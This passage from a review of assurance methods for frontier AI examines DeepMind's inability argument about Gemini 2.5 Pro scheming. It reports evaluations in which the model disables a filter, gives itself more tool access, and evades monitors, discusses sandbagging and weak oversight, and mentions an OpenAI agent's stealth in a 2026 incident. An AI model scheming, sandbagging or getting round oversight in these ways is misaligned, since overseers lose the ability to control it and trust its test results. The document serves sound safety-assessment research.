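To account for doubt about independence, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the 99.5% by 90% confidence that the two methods are diverse and get 89.5%, less than the 95% from testing alone. This needs correcting, because adding static analysis should not make the reviewer less confident. If the analysis merely adds nothing when the methods are not diverse, the result should be 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

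The choice of formula matters a great deal. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the same three confidences, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, in several ways:

| Method | Relation between the sub-claims | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All needed, dependence unknown | At least 0.55 |
| Product | All needed, independent | 0.61 |
| Conditional chain | Each builds on the last, which raises the later values to 0.89 and 0.95 | 0.76 |
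| Average | Each covers an equal and separate share of the situations | 0.85 |
| Containment | The strongest covers everything the others do | 0.90 |
| Product of doubts | Independent grounds for the same claim | 0.997 |

They recommend a weighted average for arguments that go hazard by hazard, but this can overstate confidence that all hazards are managed. Suppose reviewers are 90%, 95% and 80% confident that the system will handle three groups of situations, which make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk. The weighted average, 90.5%, is a reasonable estimate of the probability that the system will handle whichever situation arises. But the probability that all hazards are managed cannot exceed 80%, the lowest of the three. A reviewer making the same mistake could average the 100 components above and report 99.3% instead of 50%.

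### The dispute over numerical confidence

Graydon and Holloway tested twelve earlier methods and concluded that such methods "require further validation" before anyone uses them to help approve a critical system. They complained that the inventors had mostly illustrated their methods with examples instead of testing them in controlled experiments or against historical cases. Graydon and Holloway's tests led Bloomfield and Rushby to put logic before numbers.

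Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021) summarise why the results were unrealistic in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*. None of the methods defined what it meant for a conclusion to follow from its premises, so it was unclear what the probabilities measured. Some used Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of calculating with degrees of belief that can give strange results when many beliefs are combined. Others used Bayesian networks, diagrams of how the probability of each claim depends on others. These require someone to estimate how likely the conclusion is when some of its premises are false, so confidence in the conclusion could stay rather high even after a crucial premise turned out to be false.

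Putting logic first answers the objection about false premises, because a premise that reviewers know to be false makes the case unsound before anyone calculates anything. Bloomfield and Rushby also intended the numbers mainly to help decide how much effort to spend on less critical systems. In 2025 they added that their new formulas avoid Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. They accept that numbers can mislead, and cite the managers of the space shuttle Challenger, who relied on quantified risk estimates while engineers worried about its seals in cold weather. But they note that words can mislead too. Before the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials understood "fair chance" in different ways.

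The reply does not show where reliable inputs would come from. Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, play experts who estimated probabilities and revised them after seeing one another's answers. The panel estimated a 71% probability that harm could outpace monitoring and a 67% probability that incentives would discourage developers from shutting a model down. The estimates were fairly repeatable, each with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points over ten runs, but copies of one model can all be wrong in the same way.

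Numbers may be more useful for comparing parts of an argument. In the seven-day fragment, Barrett and colleagues calculate that refuting the doubt about monitoring would raise confidence by 8 percentage points, and refuting the doubt about the emergency protocol would raise it by 3. A team could use this to decide which doubt to investigate first, even if it didn't trust the overall confidence figure. Barrett and colleagues, like Bloomfield and Rushby, recommend the calculations mainly for such comparisons.

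Practitioners are mostly sceptical of numerical methods. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. Thirteen had a negative opinion of these methods, one had a positive opinion, two had no opinion, and three gave unclear answers. Some feared that a regulator would ask them to prove a figure such as 86%. Others doubted that experts could turn their judgements into numbers consistently, or worried that managers would trust a number with no basis in reality. The one supporter had found it useful to show experts a provisional probability and ask for their reactions.

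The interviews collected opinions and did not test how well the methods work. Diemert and colleagues recruited people from their professional networks, and only two of the 19 had used a numerical method on a real system. One was the supporter, and the other's opinion was unclear. All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent assessors, and 12 had used defeaters. One participant's organisation found about 25 new problems when it first searched its existing safety cases for doubts.

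### If the inability premise fails

When Goemans and colleagues published the template in 2024, they noted that earlier language model releases had not led to novel cyberattacks. Barrett and colleagues thought an inability argument might be adequate for the models of the time but expected developers of more capable models to need other arguments.

A test could itself refute the inability premise. Suppose testers ask a model to attack a practice network they believe is isolated, but a configuration error has left the network connected to the internet, and the model breaks into a real company's system.

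This would not strictly contradict the template's example claim, which concerns a non-expert attacking critical infrastructure. But the template is about what a model could do without safeguards, and the developer could hardly argue that a model able to break into real systems would not significantly help an attacker. The template's first decomposition also would not cover the break-in, because the model acted without a human attacker to uplift.

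The seven-day derivation would be as valid as before, and the developer could still make an inability argument for a weaker model with evidence about that model. The safety claim for the stronger model would lack support until the developer found another argument for it, but the false premise would not prove that deploying that model poses an unacceptable risk.

Goemans and colleagues name two alternatives. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards prevent the model from causing harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause harm but reliably will not. The imagined break-in would be a defeater for the control argument, because the practice network's isolation was a safeguard and it failed. If the model had also ignored signs that the company's system was real, that would count against the trustworthiness argument.

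## Google DeepMind's scheming inability case and its outside review

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. The researchers left open whether the model has such goals and argued that it could not do severe harm even if it did. Outside reviewers later checked the argument using Assurance 2.0, and some of them then tried to reuse it in a safety case for a fictional company.

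### The argument in symbols

The argument concerns two abilities. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is running. DeepMind reasons as follows:

- To cause severe harm through scheming, a model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks basic situational awareness.
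- Therefore, Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm through scheming.

Let H mean that the model can cause severe harm through scheming, S that it has top human-level stealth, and A that it has basic situational awareness. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or", including the case where both are true:

H → (S ∧ A)

¬S ∨ ¬A

Therefore ¬H

The argument is valid. If H were true, the model would have both abilities. It lacks at least one, so H is false.

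The symbols also remove an ambiguity. In ordinary English, "the model does not have stealth or situational awareness" means that it has neither, but the argument only needs it to lack one. *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025), Google's technical report on the model, says that it "does not perform competently enough on both the stealth and situational awareness challenges", which could mean that it falls short on at least one kind of challenge or on both.

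DeepMind bases its claim that a schemer needs top human-level stealth on a comparison with employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) gives the main premise as "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". To apply this to AI, DeepMind must also assume that it will oversee its models at least as closely as its staff, and that models resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight.

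The main premise is worded too strongly for its purpose. DeepMind writes that oversight has stopped all but the most skilled humans, which is why a model would need top human-level stealth. The claim in the diagram omits this exception. Taken literally, it implies that even the stealthiest human could not cause severe harm, so a model would need to be stealthier than any human.

### What the evaluations found

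Google tested a March 2025 preview of the model, giving it 50 attempts at each task. Comanici and colleagues report results for 11 tasks on situational awareness and five on stealth.

The awareness tasks mostly test whether the model notices that part of its setup is limiting it and changes that part. For example, it may have to turn off a swear-word filter to write an angry email. The model failed every attempt at eight of the 11 tasks. Its best result was 42%, on a task where it had to change the configuration to give itself access to more tools.

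In the stealth tasks, the model has to achieve a devious objective without raising suspicion. In one, it handles customer support tickets and can resolve more of them by breaking company rules, if an overseer does not catch it. The model had low success rates on three of the five tasks. It succeeded about 44% of the time on Decision Sabotage and about 35% on Oversight Pattern, which was similar to human performance.

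Google describes these results as poor on situational awareness and moderate on stealth, and attributes the low risk of severe harm to the model's limited situational awareness. The premise ¬S ∨ ¬A therefore depends mainly on ¬A. An outside group that tested a preview from May 2025 thought the model was about as capable of scheming as other models it had evaluated, but not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm by scheming.

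If the model fails a task fifty times in a row, its success rate on that task could still be as high as about 6%, the upper bound at 95% confidence. This bound assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble real use.

Two claims in DeepMind's diagram also lack a quantifier. "Model X fails on proxy tasks" is false if it means every attempt at every task, since the model succeeded in 42% of its attempts at one task. "Model X has lower performance on proxy tasks than humans" is false if it covers all five stealth tasks, since the model did about as well as people on two of them. An author could write "most tasks" instead, but would then have to argue that most tasks are enough. In DeepMind's favour, matching a few people on two tasks does not amount to top human-level stealth.

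### How the reviewers worked

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months in total. Stephen Barrett supervised the work, and he and Robin Bloomfield designed the method. The team had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified what it meant by the top-level claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

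The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. Two of them then took one branch of the argument each, looked for defeaters to every element, and criticised each other's lists. The team also modelled the system, weighed the evidence and wrote counter-cases. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to offset the developer's tendency to look for confirmation.

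The reviewers had already reached many of their final findings when they pooled their notes from the first reading. They had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before, and no other team reviewed the case without the method, so nobody can tell how much it contributed.

The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly, publishing its tests and listing its own doubts. They judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it only as research. If it was only research, many of the gaps are to be expected, and the reviewers' findings show what the case would need before anyone relied on it.

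### A top-level claim broader than the evidence

DeepMind's text is about severe harm through scheming, but the top-level claim in its diagram also covers severe harm through an honest mistake. The claim is that a given model, in a given deployment, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", where "misaligned" means having goals the developer did not intend.

The argument supports the claim that the model cannot cause severe harm through scheming, but the claim in the diagram is that it cannot cause severe harm by any route. The broader claim follows only with the added premise that a model able to cause severe harm at all can cause it through scheming. Nothing in the case supports this premise. The reviewers recommend narrowing the claim or adding arguments about the other routes.

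They understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. In that case, the support for ¬K has to come from the oversight, and tests of stealth and situational awareness provide little evidence that the model won't cause severe harm by mistake.

The wording in the diagram is also more certain than in the text, with "could not" where DeepMind's abstract has "almost certainly incapable". DeepMind never filled in the diagram's placeholders, "X" for the model and "Y" for the deployment, even though the evidence concerns particular versions of a model. The deployment is described as "internal", which might mean within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind expects the case to hold for immediate successors within four months, but gives no measurable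 conditions under which it would lapse.

### Undefined terms and missing steps

DeepMind does not precisely define "severe harm", "top human-level stealth" or "basic situational awareness". In another paper it describes severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a threshold to continue, so they used a New York law and British government guidance to set one at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

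Many steps in the case also lack warrants. CAE would require side-claims stating, for example, that the subclaims are complete and do not interact. In some places DeepMind attaches evidence to a claim without explaining why the evidence supports it. One such claim is that the test tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming would require. A description of the tasks does not establish this by itself, because the reader also needs to know what real scheming would require.

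The situational awareness branch does include a warrant: a model that fails the tasks lacks basic situational awareness. Together with "Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the tasks", it gives ¬A by modus ponens. The warrant implies that every model with basic situational awareness would pass, but a model might understand its situation and still fail because it gives up too early or uses its tools badly. It might also fail on purpose (sandbagging).

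### Disjunctive and conjunctive arguments

DeepMind's argument is disjunctive, since the absence of either stealth or situational awareness is enough for its conclusion. The reviewers advise, on factual grounds, making it conjunctive, so that both must be absent. A model with stealth but no situational awareness could still cause severe harm if its prompt supplied the information it needed. So could a model with situational awareness but no stealth, if the people around it approved of what it was doing.

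Both examples dispute the premise H → (S ∧ A), because in each the model can cause severe harm with only one of the abilities. (The second fits the broad claim about harm better, since a model that hides nothing is not scheming.) Neither shows a fault in the argument's form. An author who merely replaced ¬S ∨ ¬A with ¬S ∧ ¬A would still have a false premise, so both premises have to change:

H → (S ∨ A)

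¬S ∧ ¬A

Therefore ¬H

In words, a model must have at least one of the two abilities in order to cause severe harm through scheming, Gemini 2.5 Pro has neither, and so it cannot cause such harm. This argument is also valid. It assumes less about how harm comes about, but it requires more of the tests, which must show that the model lacks both abilities.

As an invented example, suppose a reader is 80% confident that the model lacks situational awareness and 60% confident that it lacks top human-level stealth. If these judgements are independent, the reader can be 92% confident that the model lacks at least one ability, but only 48% confident that it lacks both. Without independence, confidence that it lacks at least one is still no lower than 80%, and confidence that it lacks both is no higher than 60%. Requiring both inabilities instead of one would weaken DeepMind's case, because Google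 itself called the model's performance on the stealth tasks moderate.

The reviewers also cite CAE guidance, which discourages disjunctive arguments because adequate confidence often requires both subclaims. That is a good reason to collect evidence for both, as DeepMind did, but not to change the logic, since two separate grounds for ¬H are better than one if either would be enough.

The conjunctive argument may also be too weak. The reviewers point out that a deployment can give a model information or access it would otherwise have to find for itself, and that a model does not need stealth if nobody monitors it effectively. In a deployment with both faults, a model with neither ability might cause severe harm, which would also refute H → (S ∨ A). To rule this out, the author would have to add a premise about the deployment.

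The required level of stealth is also debatable. DeepMind notes that models may act faster than people and have more opportunities to cause harm, so they might need less stealth than a human would. The reviewers suggest lowering the threshold or arguing for stronger oversight. A lower threshold makes it more plausible that a schemer would need that much stealth, but harder to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks it.

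### Two accidents as counterexamples

The claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm" is universal, so it needs the same audit as the claims about ACAS Xu. Its domain is unclear because DeepMind does not specify what default oversight includes. DeepMind cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence in its diagram, but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph that they consider an intuitive analogy. They then looked for counterexamples and described two in detail.

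On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. The headline of the article they cite says the outage could cost "up to £2.3bn", so they treated an upper estimate as a minimum. But their figure is only for Britain, and the worldwide loss very probably exceeded their threshold of $1 billion.

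On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, which is less than half the reviewers' threshold.

Whether these accidents refute the claim depends on how broadly it is read. Read broadly, it says that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm by any route, including by mistake. The CrowdStrike outage refutes this if the company's controls count as default oversight and $1 billion of harm counts as severe. The Knight Capital accident does not, because the harm was not severe by the reviewers' own definition. DeepMind could also answer that the CrowdStrike outage did not "significantly harm humanity", but that answer is hard to assess because DeepMind did not set a threshold.

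On the narrow reading, the claim is that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm through covert sabotage. Neither accident refutes this, because nobody was acting covertly, but both give a reason to doubt it. If one bad change can pass ordinary controls by accident and do that much damage, someone acting on purpose might not need exceptional stealth. This is an undercutting defeater for the employee comparison. CrowdStrike is the stronger example because of its scale.

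DeepMind's argument about scheming requires only the narrow reading, but the top-level claim in its diagram requires the broad one. It would be equivocation to defend the narrow reading against CrowdStrike and then rely on the broad one.

The reviewers mention a third case, Société Générale, without details. The French bank lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader hid unauthorised positions. He covertly pursued aims that his employer had not approved, so the case is much closer to scheming than either accident, even though he did not want the loss. DeepMind could reply that he was one of the exceptionally skilled people its text allows for. The reviewers disagree, but to support their view they would need to describe what he did.

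### How strong the evidence is

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They graded the support in words, on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, because they thought the probabilities were too subjective and the tests too closely related for numbers to be useful.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
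| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on these tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The argument needs ¬S and ¬A, which may be true but have only weak support. The model's failures would also be fairly likely if it had the abilities but the tests did not bring them out.

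The reviewers found that nine of the 11 awareness tasks test the same thing, whether the model realises that it must edit a configuration file, so they count about three distinct tests. All the tasks take place on a Linux computer, mostly in a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up over several sessions. The reviewers consider two of the five stealth tasks informative, one in which the model must cover its tracks and one in which it must get past an automated monitor. They think the two tasks with near-human scores measure persuasion, speed or weak oversight as much as stealth.

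The two reviewers who did the grading found it valuable because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but they did not find the grades directly useful.

### The counter-cases and DeepMind's own doubts

The reviewers wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. A counter-case does not have to show that the system is dangerous.

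The reviewers' counter-case on the evaluations has six parts, and they consider any one of them sufficient if it is strong. They argue disjunctively but advise DeepMind not to, because a critic can undermine a case by finding one serious gap, while the developer making the case has to close every such gap.

The reviewers object that DeepMind did nothing to rule out sandbagging, in which a model fails a test on purpose. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model without situational awareness fails a test 95% of the time, and an aware model that tries to pass fails 10% of the time. A failure is then 9.5 times as likely from an unaware model. If half of all aware models would fail on purpose, the ratio drops to 0.95 / 0.55, or about 1.7, and a failure is only weak evidence that the model is unaware. At one point the reviewers ask for proof that no sandbagging occurred, which is more than Assurance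 2.0 requires of an empirical claim.

The reviewers also argue that systems able to cause severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which testing from the outside cannot establish. Showing a rate that low at 95% confidence would take about three billion trials without a failure. The objection is strong if the deployment needs that level of safety, but DeepMind set no target, and the reviewers inferred the high stakes from their own analysis.

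Another argument in the counter-case on human oversight is that people tire of alerts, trust automated systems too much and cannot read everything a model produces. If models help write the software that monitors them, the oversight is no longer independent of the models.

In the remaining counter-case, the reviewers argue that tests of a product are not enough without evidence about the organisation that developed it. For example, test results apply to one version of a model, so a developer that frequently updates its models needs controls to show that the results still hold. An inability claim could be true at a badly run company, but outsiders would have less reason to believe the tests behind it.

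The review lists 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. Five of these ten concern the comparison with employees. A model may have some other superhuman skill that lets it escape notice. It may also act faster than people, have more chances to cause harm, or face weaker oversight than staff do, and its developer may have financial reasons to keep oversight light. The other five concern the tests, which may be too hard or too specialised, may not bring out the model's full ability, and rely on human results that are few and noisy.

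DeepMind called its doubts about the case important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers take this to mean that DeepMind had accepted them as residual doubts. Assurance 2.0 requires developers to assess the risk from such doubts and explain why it is acceptable, but DeepMind did neither. The reviewers do not report any response from DeepMind to their findings.

### The case reworked for a robot maker

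In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tested whether they could reuse DeepMind's case as part of a safety case for a larger system. Engineers in other industries often build a safety case for a whole system partly from cases that suppliers provide for its components. For their test, the team invented RobotCorp, a company whose robots work alongside people and whose managers want a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write product software.

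It could not do so as written. DeepMind's conclusion covered only use inside Google, and the reviewers had defined "severe harm" as starting at $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was a loss of $10 million, a single death or more than one casualty. The defeaters were also still unresolved.

Barrett and colleagues also conclude that DeepMind's inability case is really a control case, because it assumes effective oversight. If O means that this oversight is in place, DeepMind's premise about the two abilities becomes:

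O → (H → (S ∧ A))

Deriving ¬H now requires O as well as ¬S ∨ ¬A. A customer who buys the model does not get Google's oversight with it, so the customer cannot assume O.

They tested whether four of DeepMind's simplifications were "true enough" for RobotCorp's purposes. DeepMind had treated human stealth as equivalent to AI stealth, and oversight of people as equivalent to oversight of AI. It had also divided situational awareness into three components, and treated a lack of stealth and awareness as an inability to cause unacceptable harm. None of the four passed the test. Three became defeaters, and the new argument made the one about oversight unnecessary.

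The new top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Barrett and colleagues allow 1 in 20,000 for human malice, 1 in 40,000 for mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for scheming, which correctly add up to 1 in 10,000. They then divide scheming into harm through the product's code and harm by other routes, and give the whole 1 in 40,000 to the first. That leaves nothing for the other routes, so the subclaims no longer guarantee the claim above them. Barrett and colleagues note that they have not yet set the allocations for this step.

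The argument about product code has three branches: the model's inability to scheme, physical limits on the robots, and checks on the code. For the checks, Barrett and colleagues withdrew the assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on people, because no measurement could show it was wrong. They replaced it with the claim that the checks stop at least a proportion E of deliberately planted harmful changes before they enter the product, with a tolerable number of false alarms. The company could test this claim, but nobody has yet set a value for E or gathered the evidence.

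The paper counts four of ten earlier doubts about oversight as "cancelled" because the argument no longer assumes that a human reviewer can outwit the agent. One of these doubts was that the agent produces more code than people can read. But cancelling a doubt removes only the premise it attacked, so if the automated checks miss too much, the same problem will reappear as a low value of E.

The claim in the inability branch is that the model "does not have both" abilities, or ¬(S ∧ A). This is equivalent to ¬S ∨ ¬A, so the branch keeps the disjunctive form that the April review had advised against. Barrett and colleagues admit that criticising DeepMind's argument while also relying on it is incoherent, and they plan to remove the branch.

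They also changed the decision that the case has to support. RobotCorp's managers now decide only whether to pay for more work on the controls and the evidence, not whether to deploy the agent. An unfinished argument can support that decision if it shows what evidence the money would buy. However, the authors did not compare the cost with the expected benefit.

Barrett and colleagues would welcome a true inability case that assumes nothing about oversight, since any customer could use it. But they expect such arguments to stop working for the most capable models, citing the stealth and situational awareness an OpenAI agent showed in a 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Google has since replaced the model in DeepMind's case with more capable ones. *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's October 2026 safety report on one of these, has separate sections on loss of control, alignment and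 AI control.

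## Language models as reviewers of assurance arguments

The outside review of DeepMind's case took about four person-months, and many cases are far longer than DeepMind's. *LLMs as Judges* mentions that a safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Researchers have tried to automate some of the reading, first with rules for detecting fallacies and more recently by giving the arguments to language models.

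### Rules for detecting fallacies

Yuan and colleagues proposed such rules in 2016. They took their vocabulary from the most frequent terms in the whole-airspace study, in which Greenwell and colleagues had found fallacies of composition. They defined symbols for objects, such as systems and hazards, and for statements, such as "is safe" and "meets the standard". Authors would write the text of each GSN box in these symbols, and software would search it for patterns typical of six fallacies.

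To detect fallacious composition, the software would look for an argument that a system is safe because its parts are safe. It would then check for a further premise that the parts do not interact. In simplified form, the complete argument is:

isSafe(part 1) ∧ isSafe(part 2) ∧ isNone(interactions) → isSafe(system)

This rule would have caught the regional argument about European airspace, but its remedy, adding a "no interactions" premise, does not suit that case because handovers between regions make the premise false. An author could still pass the check by adding the false premise. Similarly, the detector for faulty analogies looks for a premise that the differences between two systems are minor, but cannot check whether that premise is true. Yuan and colleagues report no tests of their detectors.

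Someone would also have to translate every box into symbols. Language models can do much of this, but they make mistakes. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) had Google's Gemini Pro translate 285 claims from real cases into simple logical statements. In 36 of them, the translation changed or lost the meaning. He also had the model translate the statements back into English to reveal errors, but this can miss a mistake made in the first step. If the model turns a threat assessment that somebody performed into one that "is adequate", the English version will also call it adequate and so match the faulty logical statement.

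### Four models review four cases

*LLMs as Judges*, from universities in Toronto and Ottawa, gave language models the arguments as structured prose, which sets out the elements of a diagram as labelled text. It used five published GSN cases, with between 24 and 76 elements each. The cases concern a pump that patients use to give themselves painkillers, the part of Baidu's self-driving software that predicts trajectories, a lane management system, a highly automated driving system and a messaging server. The models reviewed four of these, and some of the prompts included the fifth, with a review written by a person, as a worked example. For three of the cases, no structured prose version had been published, so the researchers wrote one by hand.

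They took four review criteria from the GSN standard, which lists them in order of increasing difficulty:

- **Argument comprehension:** the reviewer can trace how the evidence relates to each claim.
- **Well-formedness:** the argument has no loops, unsupported claims or evidence without a clear role.
- **Expressive sufficiency:** the wording is complete and unambiguous.
- **Argument criticism and defeat:** the premises together are convincing enough to support the conclusion, and the reviewer looks for defeaters.

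The four models were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. One prompt only described the task, another added step-by-step instructions, and a third added both the instructions and the worked example. With five runs of each combination, the models produced 960 reviews.

In each review, the model graded the case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). The models' average grades all lay between 2.5 and 3.75, but the models did not agree about which cases deserved which grade. Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 across the twelve combinations of criterion and prompt, and was negative in nine of them. A developer who got a bad grade from one model might therefore get a better one from another.

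One co-author rated all 960 reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), after rating a sample alongside a senior colleague and agreeing on guidelines. Nobody had a list of the real flaws in these cases, and the researchers did not obtain independent human reviews for comparison. The table gives the average ratings for the prompt with the worked example, and the last column gives the overall average for the simplest prompt.

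| Model | Informative | Coherent | Useful | Overall | Overall, simplest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

The overall averages overstate how useful the models' reviews were, because the reviews scored much higher for being informative than for being useful. Usefulness ratings with the worked example were between 3.0 and 3.6 on argument criticism and defeat, the criterion that covers whether the conclusion follows.

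The models were most useful on well-formedness, which ordinary software can largely check. In the pump case, for example, several goals share a label. GPT-4.1 found all the duplicates in one run, but none of the models did so consistently. A few lines of code would find them every time. The duplicates also caused an error in Gemini 2.0 Flash's review. Two goals are labeled G3, one about overinfusion and one about underinfusion, and the model reported that neither had any support, when only the overinfusion goal lacked it.

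On expressive sufficiency, the models often objected to documents that the case cites but that they had not been given. Some of their defeaters were also too general to help. In the Baidu case, two claims rest on the same operational testing logs. DeepSeek-R1 objected that the logs may not support both claims if they do not fully cover both design and operation. A reviewer could raise a similar objection to almost any evidence. To turn this one into a real defeater, the reviewer would have to read the logs and identify what they omit.

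### Defeaters for a cruise control system and a particle collider

In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 only to raise doubts about fragments of two industrial assurance cases, not to give a verdict. One case has 317 nodes (boxes in the diagram) and concerns an adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The other has 506 nodes and concerns the protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

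The model produced 171 defeaters, and the developers of the two cases confirmed 25% of them as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument. In a talk also called *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger (2025) adds that about 5% were beyond repair, for example because they were completely irrelevant, and that about 52% were specific about what was wrong, where and why. At least a quarter of the defeaters were therefore specific but unconfirmed, so a reviewer cannot rely on specificity to separate good doubts from bad ones.

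Eight practitioners also tried the method while working on assurance cases, and added about 32% of the generated defeaters to those cases. About 23% of the defeaters came only from people and about 30% only from the model, which suggests the two can complement each other.

Many generated defeaters are about the system rather than the reasoning. One defeater for the CERN case is that the argument relies entirely on one system to detect dangerous beam losses, and that system might fail. This is useful for an engineer to consider, but a hazard analysis should raise it too. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, ask whether searching for such defeaters adds to hazard analysis or replaces it, and whether it is worth the cost.

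Viger argues that the method is fairly safe because a mistaken defeater creates false doubt rather than false confidence, so the worst result is too much caution. This is true of each defeater alone, but Bloomfield, who also tried generating defeaters, warns that a long list can overwhelm reviewers, distract them from the main issues and replace their own thinking. A team that has answered a hundred generated doubts may also become overconfident. Graydon and Lehman point out that supervising a language model differs from reviewing an argument, and that nobody knows how well people supervise these models.

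### How far the raters agreed

Reviewers rated each defeater's "what", "where" and "why" separately as 0 (absent or unsuitable), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable). One defeater for the cruise control system was that nobody could be certain its radar and machine learning keep a safe distance, because nobody had analysed their inner workings. It scored 1 for "what", 0 for "where" because it named no particular claim, and 2 for "why".

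Viger mentions three reviewers, but the published data contains ratings from two. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what chance would produce if each rater gave each grade as often as they actually did. For the "why" of the cruise control defeaters, the raters agreed on 42 out of 75, or 56%. But both gave the top grade most of the time, so chance would produce 57% agreement, which makes kappa slightly negative.

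| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it applies | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The raters agreed least about the reasons, which matter most for deciding whether a defeater undermines an argument.

Rohlinger and colleagues then tried to automate grading the "what" and the "why". They used BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to turn the text of each defeater into a list of numbers, and trained classifiers to predict the grades. Some classifiers also used information about the part of the case that the defeater challenged. They trained the classifiers almost entirely on defeaters that the raters had agreed on, and tested them on 92 that the raters had disagreed on.

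The preferred program averaged 0.84 on the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, but this score apparently counts an answer as correct if it matches either rater. Neither rater gave any "why" in the test set a 0, so when they disagreed, one had given a 1 and the other a 2, and either answer would count as correct. The preferred program gave the "why" a 2 for 86 of the 92 defeaters, and the published tallies and kappas imply that a program that always gave a 2 would match at least one rater on 88.

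Compared with one rater at a time, the program's F1 scores were between 0.43 and 0.69. Its kappa with each rater was 0.34 for the "what" of the cruise control defeaters, but between −0.09 and 0.10 for the "why" of those defeaters and for both parts of the CERN ones. Rohlinger and colleagues had selected the test set for disagreement, which pushed the raters' kappa with each other as low as −0.50. They describe an improvement of about 40% over the raters' agreement with each other, but a program that answered at random would also look like an improvement, because its kappa would average about 0. The results give no good reason to trust the program's grades.

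### The missing answer key

Researchers could instead compare a model's defeaters with a list written by experts. Graydon and Lehman, who examined 14 works on language models and assurance cases, describe one such test. A model looked for defeaters for 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and human assessors judged that it had fully identified more than half of the defeaters on the list. But tests of this kind used examples published before the models' training data was collected, so the models may have been repeating what they had read. The examples were also small compared with real safety cases. Graydon and Lehman concluded that none of the 14 works had shown that the models were effective. They also suggested comparing models with simpler aids, such as a checklist of common defeaters for human reviewers.

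An expert's list of fallacies is also an incomplete answer key. The two reviewers in the 2006 study found largely different fallacies, so grading one against the other's list would have counted many good findings as mistakes.

Bloomfield tried to estimate how many defeaters exist. He asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to find defeaters in a report on HARDENS, the demonstration reactor protection system, and compared their lists. He then borrowed a method biologists use to count fish. They catch, tag and release some fish, then count the tagged fish in a second catch. If the two catches contain n₁ and n₂ fish, and m fish are in both, the estimated population is n₁ × n₂ / m.

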